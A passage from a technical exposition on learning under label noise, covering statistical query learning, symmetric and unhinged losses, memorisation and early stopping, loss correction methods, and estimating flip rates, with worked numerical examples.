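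The proof starts from vertex cover, a problem already known to be hard, which is to choose the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. Each point becomes a feature. Each point also gets one example, labelled positive, that lacks only that feature. Each link gets many copies of an example, labelled negative, that lacks only the features at its two ends. To reject that negative example, a rule has to require at least one of the two features, and each feature it requires makes it disagree with one positive example. The rule with the fewest disagreements therefore corresponds to the smallest cover. Because the labels are deliberately chosen to make the problem hard, the proof leaves open whether randomly flipped labels are as hard to learn from. It rules out only the direct search for the rule with the fewest disagreements.

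Angluin and Laird avoid the search when the rule is a k-CNF formula, which is a list of conditions that must all hold, each offering up to k alternatives. One condition might be "shows its working or cites a source". Their method tests each condition separately by collecting the answers that violate it and counting the positive labels among them. If the condition is part of the true formula, all those answers are wrong, and at ν = 0.3 about 30% of them will carry positive labels. If half of them are actually correct, the share will be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%, and the method drops the condition. Conditions that almost no answer violates make little difference whether the method keeps or drops them.

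With n features there are at most (2n + 1)^k conditions. For 20 features and k = 2, that is at most 1,681 checks, whereas the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of conditions. The resulting formula may not have the fewest disagreements, but it is very probably close to the truth.

### Learning from averages

The k-CNF method works because it uses only averages over many examples. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, generalized this into the statistical query model, where a learner can only ask what share of labelled examples have some property, without seeing individual examples. Each answer is accurate to within a set tolerance.

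*Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter on the model, gives an example of what this restriction excludes. A standard method for learning an "all of these features" rule starts by requiring every feature, then drops any feature that is missing from a positive example. A single wrong answer that has none of the features but is mislabelled as positive would make the student drop them all. Such errors are much less likely to mislead a student that measures how often each feature is missing from positive examples.

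Any algorithm that uses only such averages can be made to tolerate noise, because the student can calculate the clean averages from the noisy ones. Suppose the algorithm needs the share of answers that are both long and correct. Half of all answers are long, and label noise doesn't change that. If a share p of the long answers are correct, then a share ν + (1 − 2ν)p of them have positive labels. If 54% of them have positive labels at ν = 0.3, then p = (0.54 − 0.3)/0.4 = 60%, so 30% of all answers are both long and correct.

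Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any sampling error by 2.5, so the same precision requires 2.5² = 6.25 times as many examples, which is the factor 1/(1 − 2ν)² again. If ν is unknown, Kearns runs the algorithm once for each value on a fine grid and keeps the result that disagrees least with the noisy labels.

Kearns found that practically every class of rules then known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels could also be learned this way. Aslam (1995) points out in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching* that someone has to rework each algorithm individually, because there is no automatic conversion. Neural networks come close to the model when they train on large batches of fresh examples, since each update uses an average. But a large network that sees the same examples repeatedly can memorise their labels.

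A learner that works efficiently from averages may also need more data than one that searches exhaustively. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, Ilias Diakonikolas, Jelena Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) study linear classifiers under symmetric noise when a margin separates the two classes. In principle, a number of examples proportional to 1/ε is enough, but their efficient algorithm needs a number proportional to 1/ε². They also prove a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which suggests that the gap is unavoidable for efficient algorithms. At ε = 0.05 the difference is a factor of about 20, so the larger figures in the table may be closer to what an efficient learner needs than the smaller ones.

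### Parity

Parity functions are the notable exception to Kearns's result. A parity function has a hidden subset of yes-or-no features and accepts an input if an odd number of them are present. It is easy to learn from clean labels because each example gives a linear equation (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), and a student can solve the equations to find the subset.

Averages are nearly useless for learning parity rules. If all combinations of features are equally likely, any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of the inputs. Kearns proves that the true answer to any single query then hardly depends on which subset of features is hidden. Across all possible subsets of n features, the answer's variance is at most 1/2^(n+2). For 40 features, the standard deviation is at most about one in two million, which is too small to detect without an enormous sample.

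Solving the equations doesn't work with noisy labels either, because the method adds equations together and the errors accumulate. If each equation is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of ten is wrong about 45% of the time.

By the 1/ε bound, about 7,700 examples at ν = 0.3 would be enough to find the right parity rule on 40 features, but the student would have to compare about a trillion candidate rules. When Kearns wrote, nobody knew an efficient algorithm for noisy parity. So even when the noise satisfies the independence condition exactly, whether a student can learn depends on computation as well as the amount of data.

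### What a weak supervisor costs

With unequal flip rates, the student divides by 1 − ρ+ − ρ− instead of 1 − 2ν, so its sampling errors grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−). Keeping the error fixed therefore takes 1/(1 − ρ+ − ρ−)² times as many examples. The unsquared factor also appears in the guarantees that Natarajan and colleagues proved for their corrected losses.

This assumes that the student allows for the difference between the two rates. If it just counts disagreements with the noisy labels, then at ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1 the correct rule's lead over a rule that wrongly rejects correct answers is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ+ = 0.4 instead of 0.6. If ρ+ were above one half, more data would make the student more likely to choose the wrong rule.

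Here is the cost for several supervisors if 60% of answers are correct, as in the running example:

| Supervisor's accuracy | ρ+ | ρ− | 1 − ρ+ − ρ− | Multiplies the data needed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 78% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 11 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

A supervisor with 90% accuracy and equal flip rates is almost as good as a perfect one. Labels from a 60% supervisor with equal rates are worth buying only if they cost less than a sixteenth as much as the 90% supervisor's. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what labels are worth, since the value of labels from the three 60% supervisors differs by up to a factor of nine. If 90% of the answers in a population are wrong, a supervisor that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but the student would learn nothing from any number of its labels.

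Kearns allows the flip rate to change from one example to the next, even in bursts, provided that the changes don't depend on the inputs and the average rate stays below one half. Shuffling the examples then makes the errors look like ordinary noise. For example, a supervisor who gets tired and makes more errors in the afternoon does no extra harm unless the afternoon's questions also differ from the morning's.

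A student can tolerate far fewer errors when an adversary chooses them than when they are random. Angluin and Laird consider an adversary who, with probability ν, can replace an example with any other, label included. If the target error is ε, the correct rule may then disagree with a share ν of the examples, while a bad rule may disagree with as few as ε(1 − ν). The method can tell them apart only if ν is below ε/(1 + ε), and Kearns and Li proved that this limit is tight. For a target error of 5%, the student can tolerate just under 4.8% of such examples, however much data it has, compared with anything below 50% when the flips are random.

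## When does a student trained on such labels still fail?

The guarantee that flipped labels preserve the true ranking assumes a student flexible enough to learn any pattern, enough data for the flips to average out, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. Any of these assumptions can fail even when the flips depend only on the true class. A student with too little capacity can end up guessing even with unlimited data. If its capacity is too large for the amount of data, it can learn to reproduce the flipped labels.

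### Too little capacity

In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) built a counterexample from four cases. They were studying boosting, which combines simple rules into a weighted vote, but the example applies to any student whose score is a weighted sum of features.

Suppose a student gives each answer the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and accepts it if the score is positive. The four answers below are all correct, and two are identical. Their names come from Long and Servedio. The last column gives each answer's score under the weights that minimise log loss when 10% of labels flip.

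| Answer | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Puller | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

Weights of 500 and 0 give scores of 500, 10, 10 and 10, so the student accepts every answer, and its loss on clean labels is almost zero. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the same weights give a very high loss, because each flipped label on the large-margin answer has a loss of about 500.

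The ideal score for every answer is now ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9. A flexible student would give all four answers that score, but the linear student can't. Raising the penalisers to 2.2 through x₁ alone would require a weight of 110, which would also give the large-margin answer a score of 110. So w₁ has to stay near 2.5, which leaves the other three answers with scores of about 0.05.

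From there, increasing w₂ lowers the loss, because each extra unit adds 0.10 to the puller's score and subtracts only 0.02 from each penaliser's. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, with weights of 2.45 and 9.28, compared with 0.59 for the best weights that ignore x₂. The student with the lowest loss rejects both penalisers and gets half of the answers wrong. These figures assume unlimited data, so more data would not help.

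Long and Servedio prove that something similar happens at every flip rate between 0 and one half. Their result covers every smooth convex loss that never increases with the margin and falls to zero as an example is classified correctly with more confidence, including log loss and the exponential loss used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. The spacing of the points (0.02 here) has to be chosen for each loss and flip rate.

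Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, point out that the example needs a student without a constant term, since a student with one could accept every answer. Adding a mirror image of each answer, with both features negated and the true label changed to "wrong", removes this restriction. A constant would then help one half of the data exactly as much as it hurt the other, so the best constant is zero and the weights stay the same. The student also ranks the mirrored data worse than x₁ alone would, with an AUC of 0.75 instead of 1.

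Long and Servedio also ran a version with 21 yes-or-no features and 4,000 examples, in which a majority vote of the features always gives the true class. With 10% of labels flipped, AdaBoost's training error averaged 33% over 100 datasets, and two variants designed partly to cope better with noise averaged 30% and 27%.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) argues that this failure comes from the linear model, though researchers often took it to mean that convex losses can't handle label noise. The paper's boosting algorithm fails on the same data when it learns a linear model, but it finds the best predictor at any noise level when it learns a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. This is consistent with the earlier result that symmetric flips don't move a flexible student's decision boundary.

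I think the useful lesson concerns what "enough capacity" means.

The linear student could represent a perfect decision rule but not the noisy posterior, which is 0.9 for all four answers. Under label noise, a student needs to be able to represent both. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a large model's internal features, may be able to separate the classes but still be too limited to fit the noisy probabilities.

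### A loss that symmetric flips cannot reorder

The other way out is to change the loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the unhinged loss, ℓ(t) = 1 − t, where t is the score for a positive label and minus the score for a negative one. It is the hinge loss without the floor at zero, and it meets the symmetry condition from the discussion of ranking objectives: ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) is a constant K, here 2. If labels flip at rate ν, the expected loss on a case becomes

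(1 − ν)ℓ(t) + νℓ(−t) = (1 − 2ν)ℓ(t) + νK

The loss is therefore order-preserving in Haddad's sense, no matter how limited the students are. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that only symmetric losses preserve the order of all possible scorers in this way, including randomised ones, and that the unhinged loss, apart from rescaled and shifted versions, is the only convex symmetric loss.

For the four answers, the unhinged solution's weights point in the direction of the average input, after multiplying each input by its label (+1 or −1). With clean labels that average is (0.265, 0.015), and weights in that direction accept all four answers. Flipping 10% of labels multiplies both numbers by 0.8, so no decision changes. The loss has no lower limit, so training has to cap the size of the weights, but the cap doesn't affect the decisions.

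Van Rooyen and colleagues tested this on 800 training examples drawn from Long and Servedio's distribution, with a wider spacing of 0.5. With the hinge loss, the average error was 15% when 10% of labels were flipped and 42% when 40% were flipped. With the unhinged loss, the average error was zero at both rates and rose to 34% only when 49% of labels were flipped.

A strong penalty on the squared size of the weights has much the same effect with ordinary losses, because it keeps all the scores near zero, where any smooth loss is close to a straight line and so behaves like the unhinged loss. A cap on the sum of the weights' absolute values doesn't protect the student in this way, as Long and Servedio show with a different dataset.

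In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) replied to the unhinged loss by showing that robustness to noise doesn't make a classifier accurate. They move the puller much further out and the penalisers slightly further down. With their spacing set to 0.05, the puller is at about (0.05, 1) and the two penalisers are at (0.05, −0.1). The average input is then about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the penalisers a score of −0.006. The unhinged student gets half the answers wrong even with clean labels, and noise makes it no worse. It fails because the loss rewards raising a score that is already right as much as correcting one that is wrong. Log loss would classify this dataset correctly when the labels are clean, so neither loss is safer for every limited student.

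### Unequal flip rates

When the flip rates differ, the same algebra gives each class its own multiplier. At the running example's rates, the loss on correct answers is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ+ = 0.4 and the loss on wrong answers by 1 − 2ρ− = 0.8. Mistakes on wrong answers therefore count twice as much as mistakes on correct ones, although the two should count equally, so a symmetric loss doesn't remove the threshold shift. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *An Average Classification Algorithm*, conclude that no useful loss preserves the ranking of students by ordinary error for every pair of flip rates.

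Balanced error is different. If the student averages its loss separately over the cases labelled positive and the cases labelled negative, then takes the mean of the two, a symmetric loss gives

balanced loss on noisy labels = (1 − α − β) · balanced loss on true labels + K(α + β)/2

where α and β are the contamination rates from before, the shares of each labelled group that belong in the other. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove the same identity for AUC, with the loss applied to the difference in score between a case labelled positive and one labelled negative. Menon and colleagues had proved both results for the measures themselves. Extending them to symmetric losses matters because balanced error and AUC change in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow. With any other loss, an extra term remains that depends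 on the student, so a limited student may settle on a different solution from the one it would have reached with clean labels.

Learning a ranking with a symmetric loss requires applying the loss to pairs of cases. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that a flexible student trained with a symmetric loss on single cases learns only which side of the threshold each case falls on. On the six answers from the start, with clean labels, it would give A, B, C and D one score and E and F another. The ties would reduce its AUC from 0.75 to 0.625. The common symmetric losses lead to the true ranking when applied to pairs. The hinge loss doesn't, even on pairs, as Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) note in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*.

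In the 2019 experiments, a network with one hidden layer was trained on 500 examples labelled positive, 35% of them wrongly, and 500 labelled negative, 45% of them wrongly. The AUCs are averages over 20 runs, measured on clean test data and given in per cent. The sigmoid loss is a symmetric loss that levels off at both ends.

| Dataset | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss | Unhinged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
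| Spambase | 79.2 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| Waveform | 82.3 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Twonorm | 88.3 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Mushroom | 89.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |

With clean labels, the losses performed about equally well. The logistic loss would also find the true ranking given enough data and capacity, so it probably did worse with flipped labels because it fit the flips in a sample of only 1,000. The unhinged loss minimised balanced error poorly once the researchers switched to convolutional networks on images, perhaps because it has no lower bound.

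Using a symmetric loss didn't prevent overfitting either. When the networks were trained to tell aeroplanes from horses, AUC under the sigmoid loss fell as training went on, though more slowly than under the ordinary losses. The identities describe averages over the whole population, and a network that trains repeatedly on one sample can fit the particular flipped labels in that sample.

### Too much capacity for the data

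The earlier argument that log loss leads a student to the noisy posterior assumed that many answers look alike. In a real training set, nearly every answer is worded differently. A large enough network can tell them all apart, and its training loss is lowest when it outputs 1 for every answer labelled positive and 0 for every other. A student that does this reproduces the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so in the running example it is 78% accurate on its training answers.

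In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard set of 50,000 small images with random ones, and ordinary image networks still learned to fit the training labels perfectly. Accuracy on new images was no better than chance because the random labels carried no information. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose with the share randomised.

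Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, and their networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. With ten digits, about 10.9% of the labels in such a mixture are correct and 9.9% go to each wrong digit, so the correct label is only about one percentage point more common than each wrong one.

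The two results are compatible, because Rolnick and colleagues added noisy examples while keeping all the clean ones, whereas randomising labels in a dataset of fixed size also destroys correct labels. They found that the number of examples needed grew with the dilution, which fits the earlier sample-size bounds. Their experiments support the claim that a network can learn when the correct label has only a very small lead, given a lot of data, but they don't show that it can tolerate that much noise when the number of labels is fixed.

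### When fitting every label is harmless

The effect of memorisation on new cases depends on how far each flipped label's influence spreads. Suppose an answer's text determines whether it is correct, and similar answers have the same true class. A student that copies the label of the most similar training answer fits its training set perfectly. On new answers it makes mistakes at the same rates as the supervisor, so its accuracy is 78%, its AUC is 0.80, and the performance gap recovered is zero. With more data, the nearest training answer would be more similar to the new one, but its label would be no more reliable.

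If the student instead takes a majority vote of the labels on the 25 most similar answers, it misjudges a correct answer only when at least 13 of those labels are flipped. This happens less than 2% of the time when ρ+ is 0.3. The chance of misjudging a wrong answer is negligible, so with 60% of answers correct, the student's error is about 1%. The student does much better than its supervisor because it no longer fits its training labels.

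A third student could use the majority vote everywhere except at the exact training answers, where it repeats the recorded label. It fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its error on new answers is still about 1% because a new answer almost never exactly matches a training answer. Fitting every training label exactly (interpolation) is therefore harmless if the exceptions affect few enough new answers. If 10% of new answers were close enough to a training answer to be given its label, the error would rise to about 3%.

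Real networks fall somewhere between the first student and the third. On images with partly randomised labels, test error rose with the noise, which shows that the networks' exceptions often aren't narrow. Even when interpolation doesn't harm predictions on new cases, the student can't be used to find mistakes in its own training labels, because it reproduces every one of those labels.

### Stopping before the flips are learned

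Networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise individual labels, and a simple model shows why. Suppose 100 correct answers share a feature, such as showing their working, and each also has a detail found in no other answer. At ρ+ = 0.3, 70 of them have positive labels and 30 negative. The student starts by giving each answer a 0.5 probability of a positive label. Under log loss, gradient descent changes a feature's weight in proportion to the sum, over the answers with that feature, of the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. For the shared feature this sum is 70 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5 = 20. For a unique detail it is 0.5 or −0.5, so the student initially learns the shared feature 40 times as fast.

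Learning on the shared feature stops when the probability reaches 0.7, because the gradients from the 70 correct labels (0.3 each) then cancel those from the 30 flipped labels (0.7 each). At that point the student has learned the correct noisy posterior, and further training can only fit the unique details. If training continues, the student memorises the supervisor's mistakes faster than it becomes surer of the correct labels, because each flipped label has the larger gradient.

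Early stopping is meant to end training between the two phases. It doesn't require clean labels, because AUC on held-out noisy labels rises and falls with the true AUC. In the running example, a fall in the true AUC from 0.95 to 0.90 would lower the noisy-label AUC by about 0.03, so the held-out set has to be large enough to detect a drop that small.

Stopping early may also make a student miss real but rare patterns. A feature shared by only five correct answers has an expected gradient of 1 at the start, just twice that of a detail unique to a single answer. A student that stops before it learns the flips may therefore not learn this feature either, and it will then rank the cases that depend on it too coarsely. Collecting more examples of the rare pattern solves this, but training longer on the same examples doesn't.

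Incomplete training can even keep a student with too little capacity from failing. On the four answers, the first step of gradient descent from zero weights points in the direction of the average input, as the unhinged solution does, so the student accepts all four. It starts to reject the penalisers only later, once w₂ overtakes w₁. Stopping early doesn't protect boosting in this way, because boosting adjusts one weight at a time. Long and Servedio show that if the four points are rotated suitably, the first round of boosting produces the bad solution.

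### What happens to the ranking

| Premise that fails | Effect on the ranking, with flips still class-conditional |
|---|---|
| The student can represent the noisy posterior | It can be wrong at any flip rate above zero, and more data doesn't help. A symmetric loss stops the noise from making it worse, but the student may rank badly even on clean labels. |
| There is enough data for the student's capacity | On training cases it follows the recorded labels. On new cases it can be anything from almost intact to no better than copying the supervisor's verdicts. |
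| Training reaches the minimum loss | Distinctions shared by many cases survive, while rare ones may be missing. With limited data or capacity, the ranking may be better than at the minimum. |
| The loss rewards more than the right side of a threshold | Cases on the same side can end up tied, even with unlimited data and capacity. |

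## What does correcting the loss add?

Loss correction uses the flip rates to change the training loss, so that a student given noisy labels is trained to predict the true ones. With two classes and a flexible student, class-conditional flips don't damage the ranking, so the correction fixes only the threshold and the probabilities. A student can gain more if it has too little capacity or has to choose between three or more classes.

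### An unbiased loss

Natarajan and colleagues look for a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the possible flips equals the ordinary loss ℓ on the true label. Write t for the student's score. In the running example a correct answer keeps its positive label 70% of the time and a wrong answer gains one 10% of the time, so ℓ̃ has to satisfy two equations:

0.7 ℓ̃(t,+1) + 0.3 ℓ̃(t,−1) = ℓ(t,+1)

0.1 ℓ̃(t,+1) + 0.9 ℓ̃(t,−1) = ℓ(t,−1)

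Their solution is

ℓ̃(t,+1) = (0.9 ℓ(t,+1) − 0.3 ℓ(t,−1)) / 0.6

ℓ̃(t,−1) = (0.7 ℓ(t,−1) − 0.1 ℓ(t,+1)) / 0.6

For other rates, 0.9 becomes 1 − ρ−, 0.7 becomes 1 − ρ+, and the divisor becomes 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

For answers that look like C, ordinary log loss on the noisy labels made 0.52 a better report than the true posterior of 0.70. Under the corrected loss, a student's expected loss is 0.678 if it reports 0.52 and 0.611 if it reports 0.70. These values are the same as on clean labels, so the true posterior is now the best report.

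The subtracted term lowers the loss on a positive label when the student would have done badly on a negative one. It is needed because 30% of correct answers carry negative labels, which pull the student the wrong way. Nobody knows which labels those are, so the correction offsets their expected pull through the loss on the 70% that kept their positive labels. For a correct answer, the expected coefficient on ℓ(t,−1) is 0.3 × 7/6 = 0.35 from the negative labels minus 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 from the positive ones, so the terms cancel.

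With log loss, the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus t/2 on a positive label and plus t/6 on a negative one, where t is the score. Both extra terms are linear in t, so the corrected loss has no lower limit. A network that can memorise its training set can keep raising the scores of positively labelled answers and lowering the others, and its training loss will fall towards minus infinity. The unbiased loss therefore encourages overfitting more than ordinary log loss does, even though its average over the population is right.

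The corrected loss is also noisier. The correction multiplies the gap between the loss on a positive label and the loss on a negative one by 1/0.6, so for the same noisy labels the variance grows by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The generalisation bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove loosens as the steepest slope of the loss increases. That slope at most doubles at the rates in the running example and grows fivefold when both rates are 0.4.

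Correcting the loss can also make it non-convex. The corrected loss stays convex if ℓ curves equally for both labels at every score, which is true of log loss, squared loss and the Huber loss but not the hinge loss. On a positive label at the running rates, the slope of the corrected hinge loss falls from −1.5 to −2 at a score of −1, then rises to −0.5 at a score of 1, and a convex function's slope never falls. Natarajan and colleagues point out that the population average is still the clean hinge loss, which is convex, so for linear students the sample loss is close to a convex function. Minimising the largest convex function that lies below the sample loss gives a nearly optimal answer, although that function is hard to compute in general.

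The expected corrected loss matches the clean loss for every student, however limited, so this method corrects the error of the linear student that rejected half of Long and Servedio's four answers. With unlimited data and a 10% flip rate, the student's corrected loss is the clean log loss, which it can bring almost to zero by accepting all four. Here, correction does restore an ordering that the student lost because of its own limits.

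### Different costs for the two labels

Natarajan and colleagues' second method leaves the loss alone and weights it by label. Set

w = (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2

which is 0.4 here, and charge 1 − w = 0.6 for a mistake on a case labelled positive and w = 0.4 for a mistake on a case labelled negative. Answers like D have positive labels 46% of the time. Rejecting them costs 0.46 × 0.6 = 0.276 on average, and accepting them costs 0.54 × 0.4 = 0.216, so the student accepts them, as it should.

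For any classifier, the weighted error on noisy labels equals (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)/2 times the true error, plus a constant, so ranking classifiers by either error gives the same order. In practice the student minimises a weighted convex loss instead of the error. Any convex loss, including the hinge loss, stays convex when its terms for positive and negative labels have positive weights.

Weighting the loss corrects the student's decisions but not its probabilities. A flexible student trained with weighted log loss would output 0.62 for C and 0.75 for A, where the true posteriors are 0.70 and 0.95. Weighting also doesn't help the linear student on the four answers, because equal flip rates make both weights 1/2, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

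The experiments used six small public datasets and clean test labels. One setting matches the running example's flip rates exactly, and gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Unbiased log loss | Weighted SVM | Best of three rival methods | Share of the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.1 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Diabetes | 75.5 | 66.4 | 74.7 | 65.1 |
| Thyroid | 80.3 | 92.5 | 87.8 | 69.8 |
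| German | 71.4 | 68.4 | 67.8 | 70.0 |
| Heart | 84.4 | 57.0 | 81.5 | 55.6 |
| Image | 82.6 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 57.0 |

The methods are competitive, as Natarajan and colleagues conclude, but the table is weak evidence that correction helps. It doesn't include results for the same losses without correction. On the breast cancer and German datasets, always predicting the larger class would do about as well as the best method. The abstract highlights over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of labels flipped, but that result came from a weighted SVM at equal flip rates, which made its weights equal and so made it an ordinary SVM. The result confirms that symmetric flips leave the boundary in place, but it doesn't test correction.

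Another weakness is that Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates, or the weights, on noisy labels. If they judged the results by plain accuracy, this tuning would favour the threshold that the method is meant to move.

### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend correction to any number of classes. They use the earlier matrix T, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. Their backward correction generalises the unbiased loss:

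1. Compute the student's loss for every possible label, giving a list ℓ1, ℓ2 and so on.
2. Multiply the list by the inverse of T.
3. Take the entry for the observed label as the loss on this example, and update the student as usual.

For the supervisor who chooses "partly correct" when unsure, the corrected loss on a "correct" label is 1.73 times the loss for "correct", minus 0.80 times the loss for "partly correct", plus 0.07 times the loss for "wrong".

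Forward correction changes the predictions:

1. Let the student output a probability qj for each true class.
2. Convert these into label probabilities, q̃k = Σj T(j, k) qj.
3. Apply ordinary log loss to q̃k for the observed label k, and update the student.
4. After training, skip the conversion and use the qj directly.

With two classes at the running rates, the loss on a positive label is −ln(0.6q + 0.1). On answers like C, the average loss is lowest when 0.6q + 0.1 = 0.52, which gives q = 0.70.

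Backward correction gives every student the same expected loss it would have on clean labels, so comparisons between students don't change. Forward correction preserves only the minimum. It leads to the true posterior if the loss is proper and the student can represent that posterior, but two students that haven't reached the minimum may compare differently than they would on clean labels. Its advantages are that it needs no matrix inversion during training and its loss stays bounded.

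When there are three grades, both can recover the most likely true grade in cases where noise-blind training gets it wrong. In the earlier example, "partly correct" was the least likely true grade but the most likely label, so a noise-blind student predicts it. Only one set of true probabilities fits that answer's label shares under the supervisor's T, so a corrected student predicts "correct".

Patrini and colleagues flipped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and compared the corrections by accuracy on clean test data. The percentages in the first column are the flip rates of the affected classes. The film reviews, the only two-class problem here, have a separate rate for each class.

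| Data and flip rates | Clean labels | No correction | Backward | Forward | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 5% and 40% | 86.7 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Digits, 20% | 97.9 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| Digits, 60% | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 images, 20% | 90.1 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 images, 60% | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
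| CIFAR-100 images, 60% | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

At a 20% flip rate, there was almost nothing to correct. A digit's true class is nearly certain from the image, so the most common label stays correct until more than half of a class flips. The large gains come at 60%, where the most common label is wrong. The film reviews are closer to the running example. Their flip rates move the threshold on the true posterior from 0.5 to 0.82 for a student that ignores the noise, and correcting the loss with the known rates recovered most of the lost accuracy. Patrini and colleagues don't report AUC, so we can't tell from their results whether the noise misplaced the threshold or damaged the ranking.

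Backward correction did worse than forward correction in most of these rows, despite its stronger guarantee. Both methods are optimal with infinite data, so Patrini and colleagues suspect the matrix inversion or a harder optimisation problem. The lack of a lower limit on the backward-corrected loss may also contribute.

*Label Noise* shows that forward correction can overfit too. The paper's remedy is a floor on the training loss, below which any further decrease is not rewarded. Label flips make some loss unavoidable. In the running example, where 60% of the answers are correct, no student can have an expected log loss on the noisy labels below about 0.50, even if the text determines the truth. A student that memorises every label under forward correction reaches 0.22 on its training set, so a training loss between those two numbers means that the student has started to fit the flips.

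### Correcting after training

If a student trained without noise correction already estimates the noisy posterior well, it may not need retraining. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*, Zhang, Lee and Agarwal (2021) train a network with ordinary log loss and apply the inverse of the noise matrix T to its output at prediction time. With two classes, this is equivalent to moving the decision threshold.

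On CIFAR-10 with 60% flips, this raised the accuracy of the same trained network from 58.1% to 83.5%. Retraining with forward correction reached 87.0%, and retraining with the unbiased loss reached only 70.1%. Most of the gain from correction could therefore be obtained from the noise-blind student's probabilities, without retraining. The approach depends on those probabilities being accurate, and Zhang and colleagues warn that neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Their error bound also grows as T gets closer to having no inverse.

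Flip rates can be used to correct a student's evaluation as well as its training. *Multiclass Learning from Noisy Labels for Non-decomposable Performance Measures* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2024) uses the inverse of T to recover a classifier's true confusion matrix, the table of its decisions against the true classes. Suppose a student accepts 540 of the 600 correct answers and 40 of the 400 wrong ones, so it is 90% accurate. Measured against the supervisor's labels, its accuracy is only 72.4%, below the supervisor's own 78%. Of the 580 answers the student accepts, the supervisor labels 382 positive and 198 negative. Applying the inverse of T to these counts gives (0.9 × 382 − 0.1 × 198)/0.6 = 540, the number of correct answers the student accepted.

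This calculation assumes that, within each true class, label flips are independent of the student's decisions. A student that has learned its supervisor's mistakes will agree with the labels more often than this assumption implies, so the corrected figure will make the student look better than it is.

### Estimating the flip rates from noisy labels

All of this assumes the rates are known. Noisy labels alone don't determine them, which is why two pairs of rates fitted the same labels in the six-answer example. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) makes the same point for any number of classes. Since η̃ runs from 0.22 to 0.67 on the six answers, any ρ− up to 0.22 fits, together with any ρ+ up to 0.33. Both rates could even be zero, meaning that nobody made a mistake and the answers are just uncertain. The right cut on η̃ could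 be anywhere from 0.335 to 0.61, which leaves C, D and E undecided.

Learning T together with the student under forward correction doesn't solve this problem. As the data grow, the product of T and the student's predicted probabilities converges to the noisy posterior, but the student can learn the noisy posterior itself while T stays at the identity matrix (no flips).

The usual way out is to assume that some inputs are certain. These anchor points have a true posterior of exactly 0 or 1, so their noisy posteriors are ρ− and 1 − ρ+. They also have the most extreme noisy posteriors, which leads Menon and colleagues to a simple estimator:

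ρ− = the lowest value of η̃

ρ+ = 1 − the highest value of η̃

In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) make an equivalent assumption, which they call mutual irreducibility. Neither class's inputs may be a mixture of the other class's inputs and something else. The assumption fails if even the best-looking answers are sometimes wrong. Their motivating case was a detector that has to tell neutrons from gamma rays. No laboratory can produce a pure sample of neutrons, because the fission that emits them also emits gamma rays.

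Blanchard and colleagues prove that exactly one solution meets their conditions, the one with the most label noise the data allow. If no input has a certain true label, the estimator therefore counts real uncertainty as flips. On the six answers it would give ρ− = 0.22 and ρ+ = 0.33 instead of 0.1 and 0.3, and correcting with those rates would turn A's true posterior of 0.95 into 1 and F's 0.20 into 0. The decisions would still be right. The threshold depends only on the difference between the two rates, and an estimated difference of 0.11 instead of 0.20 puts it at 0.445, just below D's 0.46.

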